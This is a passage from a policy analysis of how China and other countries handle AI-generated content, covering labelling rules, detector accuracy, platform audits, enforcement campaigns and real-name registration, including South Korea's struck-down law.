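Visible labels could limit general distrust by showing people which items to doubt, but in experiments so far their effects have been weak. In an experiment on political ads, described in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), labels slightly lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who had used AI if that candidate was from their own party or had no party. Many viewers did not notice the label. Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

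*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading AI-written article. Warning them about AI beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the article's specific claims afterwards reduced its influence, and combining a warning with a correction eliminated it.

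Labels also change what people infer from unlabelled posts, and the effect depends on how many fakes are labelled. Science Feedback found visible labels on only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. If 20% of posts are AI-made and platforms label 16.5% of those, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made falls only from 20% to 17%. If platforms labelled 90%, it would fall to 2.4%, and people could reasonably trust an unlabelled recording again. At today's coverage, labels neither reduce general distrust nor add much to it, and they probably put campaigns that honestly disclose their use of AI at a disadvantage.

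### What each position needs

The case for central control depends on exposure to synthetic content changing what people believe, and on deletion reducing that exposure. Deleting AI articles that nobody finds in a search achieves little. The case is stronger for short health videos, provided that censors who remove fake doctors leave real doctors' unwelcome warnings online. It also depends on citizens believing the authorities about which recordings are genuine. Where nobody may contradict the government, officials benefit most from the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. None of the experiments or platform measurements described here took place in a centrally controlled information environment, so all of this remains a guess for China.

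The case for openness depends on persuasive effects fading faster than further exposure renews them, on most citizens keeping a source they trust, and on distrust staying selective, so that people who have learned to doubt an anonymous clip still believe a careful newspaper. There is good evidence that the effects of a single conversation fade, but none for daily conversations.

Legal duties can work only if exposure depends on platforms' decisions. The gap between 25% on TikTok and 1% on LinkedIn, in the same four countries under the same law, suggests that exposure does depend on them, although the two platforms have very different users and subjects. But these measurements show no sign yet that the duties are working, because TikTok's figure rose from about 20% in the previous round.

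## Can platforms find and label synthetic content at scale?

A censor cannot delete synthetic content, and a platform cannot label it or rank it lower, until someone has identified it. All three positions therefore depend on identification working at the scale of a national internet. China has run the largest test of whether it does. Since 1 September 2025, its rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and have placed duties on everyone who handles a file, from the company that built the generator to the person who posts the result.

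### How China's labelling rules work

Chinese regulators first required prominent labels on fabricated audio and video in rules that took effect in 2020. Rules in force since January 2023 extended the requirement to text and images and created two kinds of label, one for people and one for machines. The Measures of September 2025 kept both, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, added the technical detail. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, examines the system's first ten months.

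A visible label is a line of text, a symbol or a spoken notice. AI companies must add one only where the content might confuse or mislead the public, and Qian notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing. The newsletter writer jeffxiong says in *The Label Mandate* that the minimum size for a label on an image is 5% of the image's height.

Every AI-generated file must carry an embedded label, whether or not the content could confuse people. The label sits in the file's metadata, the descriptive data in its header, and records that AI made the content, which company's system made it, and a reference number. Under the English text of *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in the policy database AGORA, companies are only "encouraged" to add a hidden watermark as well. This makes a large practical difference because metadata is easily lost, whereas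 a watermark is part of the picture or sound itself.

Platforms then have to check what people upload. Article 6 sorts AI content into three classes.

| Class | What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An embedded label in the file | This is AI-generated |
| Declared | No embedded label, but the user says that AI made it | This may be AI-generated |
| Suspected | No embedded label and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | This is suspected of being AI-generated |

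In every class, the platform also adds its name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so the next platform should find a label even if the original file had none.

Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a case of the kind of confusion the system is meant to prevent. In August 2025, a month before the Measures took effect, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou named Wang Hao posted an AI-generated clip of his "new Maybach", though he drives a van. Friends congratulated him, and some rang to ask for loans.

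Suppose Wang posted the clip today. If he uploaded the original file, the platform would read the embedded label and mark the clip as AI-generated. If an editing app had wiped the label but he ticked the box declaring the clip AI-generated, the platform would mark it as possibly AI-generated. If he wiped the label and declared nothing, the platform would have to detect that the clip was AI-generated. Anyone who seriously wants to deceive people will do the same, so embedded labels and declarations mostly catch honest or careless users, and the hard cases all depend on detection.

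The Measures are meant to close this gap by making evasion illegal. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and Article 10 bans anyone from maliciously removing, altering or forging a label, or from supplying tools to do so. According to jeffxiong, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), and serious cases carry criminal liability.

### How labels get lost

People often remove embedded labels without knowing they are there, for example by taking a screenshot of a picture to send to a friend. Qian lists screenshots, file format changes, re-exports from editing software and re-uploads to another platform as ways to lose the metadata that holds the label.

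Tools for removing labels are widely available. Despite Article 10, Qian found free removal programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and paid services on the shopping site Taobao. Some AI companies offer tools that erase the visible labels their own generators add. Hidden watermarks are harder to remove. ByteDance designed the one in Dreamina, its image and video generator, to survive editing and screen recording, according to jeffxiong. But heavy compression or redrawing the picture with another AI model can damage this kind of watermark.

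Article 9 also lets an AI company supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it, the user agreement spells out the user's duty to label, and the company keeps logs for at least six months. The exemption makes sense for an artist who is happy to disclose her use of AI but doesn't want a large mark across the picture. Companies have made it a paid feature. Dreamina, for example, leaves watermarks off only for paying subscribers. The embedded label has to stay in the file, but a screenshot of an unwatermarked picture has no label of any kind. Investigators who suspected something could still trace the subscriber through the company's logs, but a viewer could not. ByteDance's overseas video generator Seedance 2.0 leaves off the watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

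Once the labels are gone, platforms fall back on classifiers, programs trained to tell AI-generated content from human work. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but 55% when AI had changed only part of a real photograph. Other detectors scored up to 40 percentage points lower on images from generators not represented in their training data. A careful forger would choose partial edits, since a real street with an added fire is more convincing than an invented street.

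Detectors also flag human work. Users of Weibo and Rednote, two large Chinese social platforms, complain that the platforms mark their own writing as AI because it follows a popular template. Digital artists find "may contain AI" labels on pictures they drew, and some now livestream themselves drawing as proof. TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Rednote labels unmarked AI posts itself and then shows them to fewer people, so a wrongly flagged artist loses part of her audience. Qian thinks the two kinds of error make each other worse, because people who have been wrongly flagged look for ways to avoid the detector, and the tools they find make detection worse for everyone.

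The national standard specifies how big a label must be but sets no minimum share of unlabelled AI content that a platform must find. Official guidance on detection is vague and non-binding. A platform could therefore claim to comply whether it catches 20% or 80% of this content.

### A detector and 130 million videos

Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to Qian. At that volume even a good detector makes a lot of mistakes. Imagine one that catches 90% of unlabelled AI videos and wrongly flags 2% of human-made ones, which is better than the detectors in the tests above. If *p* is the share of uploads that are unlabelled AI videos, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *a* the share of human work it wrongly flags, then

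share of flags that are right = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

Nobody knows *p* for China, so the table tries two values.

| Per day | If 10% of uploads are unlabelled AI | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI videos | 13 million | 1.3 million |
| Caught | 11.7 million | 1.17 million |
| Missed | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Human videos wrongly flagged | 2.34 million | 2.57 million |
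| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |
| Reviewers on shift, at 200 checks each | about 70,000 | about 19,000 |

The detector is the same in both columns. Its flags become less reliable only because there is less synthetic content to find, so an effective labelling law would make the detector look worse.

At 200 checks a day, a reviewer has about two minutes per video. With two days off a week, the platforms would need to employ roughly 98,000 reviewers in the 10% case and 26,000 in the other. This is expensive but not absurd, given that American platforms already employed tens of thousands of reviewers in 2020. But two minutes may not be enough, because people often can't identify a good deepfake by watching it either, and a reviewer may have to ask for the raw footage or look through the account's history. At 20 minutes per video, the 10% case needs about 700,000 reviewers on shift.

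A platform can make the detector more cautious. Suppose it then wrongly flags only 0.2% of human videos but catches only 60% of AI ones. If 1% of uploads are unlabelled AI videos, three-quarters of its flags are now correct and about 5,200 reviewers can check them, but the detector misses 520,000 AI videos a day instead of 130,000. If 10% of uploads are unlabelled AI videos, it misses 5.2 million a day.

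Article 6 lets a platform bypass the reviewers by labeling a video as suspected AI. In the 10% case, that would put a false label on 2.34 million human-made videos a day, or about 850 million a year. Viewers would learn that many of the labels were wrong, and creators would have good reason to look for tools to remove them.

### What the Chinese campaigns counted

Chinese regulators enforce the rules mainly through campaigns, each of which ends in a set of totals. These are the main ones from 2026.

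| Announced | Reported result | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 13,421 accounts penalised, over 543,000 items removed | Unlabelled AI content |
| 28 April | Three ByteDance apps penalised | Poor labelling |
| 6 July | Over 6 million items, 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products | Unfiled models, weak filtering, manipulated training data, poor labelling |
| 2 September | 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, 2,400 sites and apps | Fakes, vulgarity, impersonation, harm to children |
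| 1 December | 475,000 microdrama takedowns | Vulgar or formulaic content |

*China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes the February action as the first big one that regulators disclosed under the Measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) provides the date. The technology news site TechNode reported that the offences included made-up stories and impersonation of public figures, so even this total covers more than missing labels.

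In April the CAC turned to the companies that make the tools, penalising the video editor CapCut, the chatbot app Maoxiang and Dreamina, all owned by ByteDance, for failing to identify AI content clearly. TechNode lists the penalties as formal interviews, orders to fix the problem and warnings, which a company of ByteDance's size can easily absorb. But Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) adds that regulators also penalised the individuals responsible, which may worry managers more than a fine on the company would.

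The July and September totals come from two phases of one campaign, which began in April. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) lists poor labelling as one target of the first phase, alongside AI services that had skipped the required filing. The second phase, described in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), targeted harmful content. Xinhua's Chinese notice, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), gives examples including invented disaster scenes, celebrities' faces swapped into kissing videos, disturbing cartoons aimed at children, and crude AI remakes of classic novels, which the CAC calls "digital slop". Regulators would have removed most of this even if it had been perfectly labelled, so the 5.61 million figure is very little evidence of how well labelling works.

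It is also small compared with the number of uploads. The later phase averaged roughly 97,000 items a day over about eight weeks. Even if every item had been a video, that would be 0.07% of daily uploads. If 1% of uploads were unlabelled AI content, the campaign would have removed about one in 13 of them.

The totals should not be added together. *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, gives an early May figure of 98,000 accounts. That is over seven times February's figure and nearly four times the 26,000 that the CAC reported for April to July, so the three numbers must cover different periods or actions. Regional and national figures don't match either. jeffxiong reports that a 2025 campaign removed 960,000 items across China, while the province of Zhejiang alone "intercepted" more than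 25 million, presumably by blocking them before anyone saw them.

Platforms probably catch reposted material much better than new material. Xinhua reports that Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and others have expanded their databases of faces, voices and known violations. Software can quickly match an upload against such a database, so a reposted banned clip should not last long. A new clip of an ordinary person has no match in the database, so the platform has to rely on its classifier.

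The only outside evidence on Chinese compliance is anecdotal. In February a researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. In early June, well into the new campaign, Qian still found many unlabelled videos that were clearly AI-generated on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. Neither researcher took a sample that could give a percentage. By its own count, Rednote dealt with nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts from January to April, besides a much larger number of AI-run accounts. That is about 1,250 posts a day out of more than 9 million, or one in 7,200. Either such fakes are very rare on Rednote or it misses most of them, and its figures don't show which.

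Qian thinks regulators do not expect full compliance, but tolerate some evasion and use campaigns to remind everyone that they are watching. This fits the pattern of the announcements, but nobody can tell whether evasion stays within any limit without measuring its rate.

### The microdrama purge

Microdramas are a rare case where a Chinese regulator has published figures for both releases and removals. In September, Wang Xiaoliang, an official at the broadcasting regulator, said that producers had released about 430,000 microdramas in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times the total for 2025, and had used AI for more than 90% of them (Cui, 2026, *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom*). Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos* (2026) puts releases at 490,000 by the end of September.

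The regulator announced on 1 December that it had taken down 195,000 harmful or vulgar microdramas and 280,000 formulaic ones this year. The Chinese text of China National Radio's *广电总局部署微短剧专项治理 切实解决低俗化等问题* (2026) shows that these figures count takedowns, so a series that ran on several platforms can count several times. The total is close to the number of series released by September, but that doesn't mean China deleted a year's worth of them, as Landymore's headline said. If the average removed series ran on four platforms, the 475,000 takedowns amount to about 119,000 series, or a quarter of those released by September. Some of the removed series may also date from before 2026.

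The unit also matters for the trend. Wang reported 68,000 removals in September, and the Chinese edition of TMTPost published a figure of 75,000 in early November. Both seem to count series. The rise from 75,000 to 195,000 in under four weeks might be a real surge, since the regulator had opened a new two-month campaign on 1 November. The same rise would also appear if only the unit had changed and each series had run on 2.6 platforms on average.

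The regulator removed microdramas for what they showed, and AI detection played almost no part. Because more than nine in ten microdramas use AI, a platform could label all of them without a detector and be right over 90% of the time. Under the regulator's December rules, platforms must cut back sharply on stock plots such as the domineering boss, rebirth, sweet romance and time travel, and stop recommendation systems from favouring them. Whether a plot is "formulaic" is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a video contains a cloned face, so there is no way to say how many of the 280,000 takedowns were errors. *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Beijing lawyer Guo Xiaowei as saying that a rich character does not prove that a drama promotes materialism, and that a removal should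 cite the episodes, scenes and rules concerned.

The new rules also require a person to review every microdrama before release, and individuals must upload theirs through a dedicated channel. Reviewing them all is feasible. About 1,800 were released each day up to September, so if each lasts 90 minutes and a reviewer can watch six hours a day, about 450 reviewers could see everything. The method would not work for all of China's daily video uploads, which outnumber microdrama releases by about 70,000 to one. Advance review suits microdramas because they come from studios and pass through a few apps.

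Platforms learned of some stolen faces through complaints. A stylist who specialises in traditional Chinese dress accused an AI costume drama, *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, of using her photographs to create a vulgar villain. The microdrama app Hongguo removed the series because the producer could not show that it had the rights to its source material, and suspended the studio for 15 days. Hongguo has since reviewed about 15,000 AI-related productions and acted against hundreds, according to Jiemian's *After a flood of AI-generated dramas*. Because Hongguo asked the producer for proof of rights, it did not have to prove where the face came from. This works with studios, which have contracts and want to be paid, but an anonymous account can disappear.

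### Platforms that label voluntarily

Large Western platforms promised to label AI content before any law required it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this in October 2025 by posting 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, just under a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool.

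Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains one of the metadata formats involved, worked out why so many labels were still missing.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it failed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's labels |
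| Pinterest | 67% | Google's labels |
| YouTube | about half | Meta's labels, among others |
| TikTok | about a third | Meta's labels, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The format that Google and OpenAI use |

The files contained labels, but the platforms looked for them in different places. Google and OpenAI use different versions of a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), while Meta writes its label in an ordinary photo-metadata field. If the test items came in equal numbers from the three companies, a platform that could read only two companies' labels would score 67%.

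A binding standard should fix this failure. GB 45438-2025 prescribes a single method of embedding the label for each type of file, so Chinese platforms should know where to look. This is probably the best feature of the Chinese system, and other countries could copy it without giving officials the power to remove posts. A common format does not help, however, when a file has lost its metadata.

The audits were an easy test in that respect, because Indicator posted known AI content from well-known generators and did not disguise it. People who set out to deceive do disguise their content, which may partly explain why most of the AI-made misinformation in Science Feedback's European sample carried no visible label. Both audits also predate the EU's Article 50 duties, so a third would be a useful check on whether the law has changed anything.

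No comparable audit of Chinese platforms seems to exist, so Douyin's labelling rate can't be compared with Instagram's 14% or LinkedIn's 67%. A researcher could measure it by posting 500 AI clips with their embedded labels intact, 500 with the labels stripped out and 500 human-made clips, then counting how many in each group the platform labels. The human-made clips are needed because a platform could score perfectly on AI clips by labelling everything. Indicator's published results include no such control. In China, though, a researcher who posted AI clips without declaring them would break Article 10, under an account tied to her legal identity, so the regulator would have to approve the audit or run it.

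### Limiting reach

During 2026 several platforms outside China stopped relying on labels alone and began to limit how many people see AI content. The trade site Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists the changes. In January YouTube closed 16 channels that together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. At the end of July LinkedIn added a button for reporting AI junk and started using classifiers to recommend less of it. In August Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. Meta now scans advertisements for undisclosed AI, which has become one of its main reasons for rejecting them. TikTok still relies on labels and has applied more than three billion.

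Like the Chinese figures, these numbers leave out the content that platforms missed. If TikTok had labelled only a third of its AI videos, the share it labelled in the March audit, three billion labels would imply another six billion unlabelled videos. The YouTube closures are more informative because view counts are available. The sixteen channels averaged nearly 300 million views each, so a few decisions removed material with a huge audience. YouTube also did not have to judge each clip. According to Compare the Cloud, the platforms' policies all depend on whether a real person had any part in making the content, and a channel posting near-identical videos all day is a fair sign that nobody did.

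Platforms' commercial motive for policing AI content varies. Qian argues that Rednote goes well beyond what Chinese law requires because its business depends on users believing they are talking to people, whereas a platform that earns money from traffic has less reason to be strict. Open environments also rely on commercial motives, but without a regulator behind them. A company may stop demoting AI content when that content becomes profitable, and an American creator whom YouTube removes by mistake has little recourse beyond YouTube.

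Focusing on the most-watched videos also greatly reduces the number of reviewers needed. If 1% of China's daily videos attract 90% of the views, that 1% is 1.3 million videos, and 6,500 reviewers on shift could spend two minutes on each without a detector to select them. At 20 minutes each, the work would take 65,000 reviewers. The other 99% would go unchecked, so plenty of AI content would stay online, but people would see little of it.

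However, nobody knows which videos belong to the 1% until people have started watching them. A day's delay does little harm for an AI microdrama, but a fake recording of a bank's chairman announcing that the bank has run out of money might cause a run that emptied it before a reviewer opened the file. If the recording spread through private messages, no view count would ever alert a reviewer to it.

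## Do real-name systems keep out false content and automated accounts?

Real-name registration ties each account to a verified legal identity, even if other users see only a pseudonym. This lets a platform check who is uploading when it cannot check every file. China has built the most complete real-name system. South Korea tried a simpler one for five years, until its Constitutional Court struck it down.

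### How China ties accounts to people

The Chinese authorities made internet cafés record customers' identity cards in 2002, and the main microblogs introduced real-name registration in 2012. Compliance was poor at first. *Real-Name Registration Rules and the Fading Digital Anonymity in China* (Lee and Liu, 2016) describes companies that held back because verification was so expensive. Sina, which ran the microblog Weibo, warned its American investors that the government might shut the service down for breaking the rules. In February 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) extended the requirement to practically every online service, effective 1 March.

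Chinese platforms link accounts to people by asking for a phone number. Anyone who buys a SIM card in China has to show an identity card, so the phone company knows whose number it is. *The Value of Social Media Anonymity* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds that a face scan then compares the user with the photo on the identity card, which should stop people from registering under somebody else's name. Later measures made some of this identity information public and moved other parts to the state.

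| Layer | Since | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number and identity card, with a face match | 2015 for nearly all services | The platform learns the user's name and ID number |
| Location tag | April 2022 on Weibo, then on other platforms | Everyone sees the user's province or country |
| Legal name on the profile | Late 2023, for the largest accounts | Everyone sees the name |
| National network ID (voluntary) | July 2025 | The state knows the identity, and the platform receives a code |

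Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023) reports that the name rule applied first to Weibo users with more than a million followers, and that Weibo planned to extend it to those with half a million. Tu Pao Ding, a pseudonymous book reviewer with two million followers, announced that she would leave Weibo before the rule took effect.

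To get a network ID, a user scans an identity card and her face into an app made by the Ministry of Public Security, according to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2025). She receives a string of letters and digits that contains no readable information about her, according to *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025). Platforms that accept it may not store her real identity. The newspaper 法治日报 (Legal Daily) reported 40 million holders and 280 million authentications after a year, in *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026). That is under 4% of China's internet users, and an average of about seven authentications per holder.

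The network ID protects people from careless companies but gives the state more power over individuals. A critic quoted in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) points out that a user banned from one platform could previously turn to another, whereas revoking a network certificate could shut her out of everything. In November 2026, eleven agencies issued further rules to make "distributed digital identities" work across different systems (People's Daily Online, 2026). In *New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* (2026), Chinese Human Rights Defenders expects these rules to erode the remaining anonymity.

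### Two ways a name could help

One argument for registration is that people lie less when others can hold them to account. Suppose someone gains *b* from a post, has a probability *p* of being identified, and loses *L* if punished. He posts when

*b* > *p* × *L*

Suppose someone would gain 5 from posting a false rumour and lose 100 if punished. If the police have a 2% chance of finding him, his expected loss is only 2, so he posts. If real-name registration raises that chance to 90%, his expected loss is 90, so he doesn't post.

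Real-name registration also deters a worker from truthfully reporting that her factory dumps waste in a river if her employer can have her punished. Deterrence improves what people read only if punishment falls mostly on lies. That did not happen in a case Gao and colleagues describe, where police used a doctor's registered identity to find and detain him after he questioned the safety of a medicinal liquor.

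The other argument concerns automated accounts, and it rests on scarcity. An operator can create any number of personas with AI, but each person has only one legal identity. If each account earns *e* a day and lasts *m* days before the platform bans it, opening it pays when

*m* × *e* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of an identity to register it with. At 1 yuan a day for 30 days, an identity costing more than 30 yuan makes the account a loss. Without registration *c* is close to zero, and the operator can replace banned accounts almost for free.

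### What happened on the stock forums

Stock forums are a good place to test deterrence because researchers can check posts against companies' later results. Gao and colleagues studied Guba, China's most popular stock forum, which has a separate board for each listed company. They reasoned that the 2015 rule should matter most for the companies people discussed most, so they measured each company's exposure to the rule by its number of posts in 2014. They followed 1,477 companies from 2010 to 2019 (14,770 firm-years) and compared changes at the more and less exposed companies.

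After the rule, a company one standard deviation more exposed than another had 12.9% fewer posts. The posts were shorter, repeated public material more often, and contained fewer figures and personal opinions. The balance of opinion also shifted sharply from negative to positive. Before 2015, a high share of negative posts predicted disappointing earnings. That predictive power fell by 78% afterwards, while positive posts predicted good earnings just as well as before.

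Firm value, measured as shares plus long-term debt relative to total assets, was 5.02% lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure, or about 667 million yuan ($95 million) for the average company. This percentage and the one for posts are slightly too high, because the formula behind them treats a fall as a rise. The coefficients imply about 11.4% fewer posts and a 4.8% lower value. The more exposed companies also wrote less about their future prospects and had to correct their financial accounts more often. Newspaper coverage of the same companies did not change, which suggests that the cause lay in social media.

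Chinese share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, a few months after the rule, and the stocks that small investors talk about most may have fallen hardest even without it. Gao and colleagues partly address this by looking at the five days around the February announcement, long before the crash, when heavily discussed companies lost 2.5% and the others 1.8%. But that gap is far smaller than the later one.

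Zhang reached the opposite conclusion in *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*. China's two most popular investment platforms started verifying identities at different times after the Cybersecurity Law, so the later one could serve as a comparison. Information quality improved on the platform that verified first. The improvement came from people who kept posting, mainly very active users who became more careful. Zhang found no sign that self-censorship lowered quality among other users.

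A third study supports Gao and colleagues' findings. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, *Does mandatory real-name identification improve the informativeness of social media?*, forum sentiment lost 69% of its ability to predict unexpected earnings. The loss came mainly from users with many followers, whose language became vaguer. Yet the share of posts making predictions fell by only 0.6%, and the share making definite statements by 1.1%. If those figures are right, most of the forum changed little, and its predictive value had come from relatively few posts.

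### How the studies could all be right

The studies measure different things. An average can improve while important information disappears, as in this invented forum:

| Posts per day | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate good or neutral news | 50 | 45 |
| Accurate bad news | 20 | 5 |
| False | 30 | 10 |
| Share of posts that are accurate | 70% | 83% |

Registration worked if the forum is judged by the accuracy of a typical post, but it failed investors who needed warning of a fraud, because three-quarters of the warnings have gone. Reports from very active users also fit this pattern, since a person who becomes "more prudent" may stop sharing well-founded suspicions that she cannot prove as well as rumours.

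The dates are harder to reconcile. Gao and colleagues treat 2015 as the year anonymity ended everywhere. Zhang's comparison works only if at least one of the two largest investment platforms was still not verifying users when the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. Lee and Liu also described enforcement as far from satisfactory in early 2016. If Guba's checks were weak until 2017, the crash or fear of the rule caused part of the 2015 effect. A month-by-month comparison of posts by verified and unverified Guba users would do much to settle this.

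The comparison between platforms could overstate the effect of verification. If careless posters moved to the forum that had not yet started verifying users, the verified forum would look better and the other one worse, even though the total amount of rumour had not changed. But most of the improvement came from users who stayed, so movement cannot explain all of it.

Later data from Guba will not help much, because deletion affects them too. *The Costs of Silence* examines a 2023 campaign in which regulators strictly censored negative Guba posts about companies in the name of fighting misinformation.

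On the evidence so far, registration makes people more careful. Its best-documented drawback is the loss of accurate bad news, which is a serious problem for resilience.

### Location tags on Weibo

Weibo's location tags were meant to expose foreigners who posed as Chinese citizens. Weibo introduced them for all posts and comments at noon on 28 April 2022, 16 minutes after announcing them. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses comments on 165 large government and media accounts, which Yang and Xu were already recording at the time. They saved the top comments on each new post every five minutes and so captured most of them before censors could remove them. Because of a glitch, Weibo also displayed tags on old comments for about 12 hours, so Yang and Xu could see where people had been writing from before the change.

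Overseas users' comments on posts about international affairs rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post, then gradually fell back over ten days. Domestic users participated less in discussions of particular provinces.

| Top comments per post about a province | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| From users in other provinces | 6.10 | 0.42 |
| From users in that province | 1.85 | 0.15, with a quick recovery |

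The share of critical comments on these posts fell too, largely because outsiders had written many of them.

Fear of the state does not explain this well, since domestic users commented as much as before on national and international subjects. Yang and Xu argue that insults from other users discouraged people from commenting on places other than their own. Once commenters' provinces became visible, replies insulting people for where they came from rose sharply. For example, when a user in Fujian wrote that the mafia was everywhere in the north-east, others replied by bringing up Fujian's reputation for fraud.

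The data cover only the most prominent comments on official accounts, and only 11 days after the change, so the long-run effect may be smaller. The overnight fall of 93% is so large that Weibo might also have changed how it selected top comments, although total comments on these posts fell as well. Li, Xu and Guo (2026) analysed over 160,000 Weibo comments in *Location, Location, Reaction* and argue that the tags can either silence negative comments or provoke more, depending on where people are commenting.

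The tags also fail against the accounts they were meant to catch. An operator abroad can get a Chinese tag by renting a phone or a server inside China, which makes the account look more trustworthy than it did before. In Yang and Xu's study, the tags made discussion less critical without officials deleting any comments, an effect a government may welcome even if it did not plan it.

### South Korea's experiment

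South Korea is the main case of a democracy requiring people to use their real names online. From July 2007 its largest websites had to verify users before letting them comment, usually by checking their name against the resident registration number that every citizen has. Users could still post under a nickname. In 2009 the government extended the requirement to sites with at least 100,000 visitors a day, after the actress Choi Jin-sil, the target of vicious online rumours, killed herself.

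When the law began, about 14% of comments were abusive, and Korean measurements afterwards found falls of only one to two percentage points. So about nine in ten abusive comments were still posted, by people who knew that the site could identify them. Many abusive commenters write in anger or believe that they are right, and they do not estimate the expected loss, *p* × *L*. Other users still saw only a nickname, so commenters did not face the disapproval of people they knew.

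The law also covered only companies that Korea could regulate. In 2009 Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying its users, and Koreans got round this by choosing another country in the settings. Korean websites then had to pay for verification while competing with foreign sites that did not. China blocks most of the foreign platforms its users might move to, which is a major reason registration has lasted there. In an open country, users can avoid a real-name rule by moving to foreign platforms unless the government blocks them.

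In July 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of 50 million people. The data included names and resident registration numbers. Forcing websites to collect identities had given thieves a reason to attack them. Anyone with a stolen name and number could also use that information to pass the identity check on another website.

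In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. It found that the law certainly restricted free expression but had uncertain benefits, since illegal posts had not clearly decreased and users had moved to foreign sites. A separate requirement to verify the identity of people who commented on elections remained until the court struck it down in 2021.

South Korea's real-name rules left hundreds of companies holding copies of the same identity records. China's network ID avoids this problem because platforms that use it no longer need to store the records. But it replaces many targets for hackers with a single, very large one, and it does nothing to strengthen the weak effect of real-name rules on abuse.

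### Rednote's AI-run accounts

Chinese platforms have checked users' identities for years, so they offer a fair test of the scarcity argument. In March 2026 RedNote announced penalties, including bans, for what it called AI "hosting". *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* (Li, 2026) describes accounts on which software writes and publishes posts and generates comments, private messages and group chats, so that the accounts appear to belong to active people.

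Qian's study of the labelling rules reports that Rednote acted against more than 800,000 such accounts from January to April, or about 6,700 a day. A later and less reliable count, from the commentator 爱喝汤的南方人 (2026) in *小红书封禁42万AI托管账号，AI赋能新电商为何先要“去伪存真”？*, puts the cumulative total at 420,000 in August. A running total cannot shrink, so the two figures must use different definitions.

Even the lower figure means that real-name registration has not kept automated accounts out, though it may have reduced their number. Facebook, which does not check identity documents when people sign up, reported removing about a billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025, equal to roughly a third of its monthly users. Rednote's 800,000 AI-run accounts come to about 0.3% of its roughly 300 million monthly users. The comparison is rough, because Facebook counts all fake accounts, including many that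 it stops within minutes of registration, while Rednote counts only the AI-run accounts it found. Still, the gap is so wide that the phone check probably stops a good deal of crude mass registration.

The remaining accounts get past the check in several ways. The simplest is for a real, registered user to hand her account to an AI agent, which breaks no identity rule and leaves every detail in the register correct. Registration establishes who is responsible for an account but not who is typing, so the identity check is no more effective against these accounts than an ordinary password, and Rednote has to detect them by their behaviour instead.

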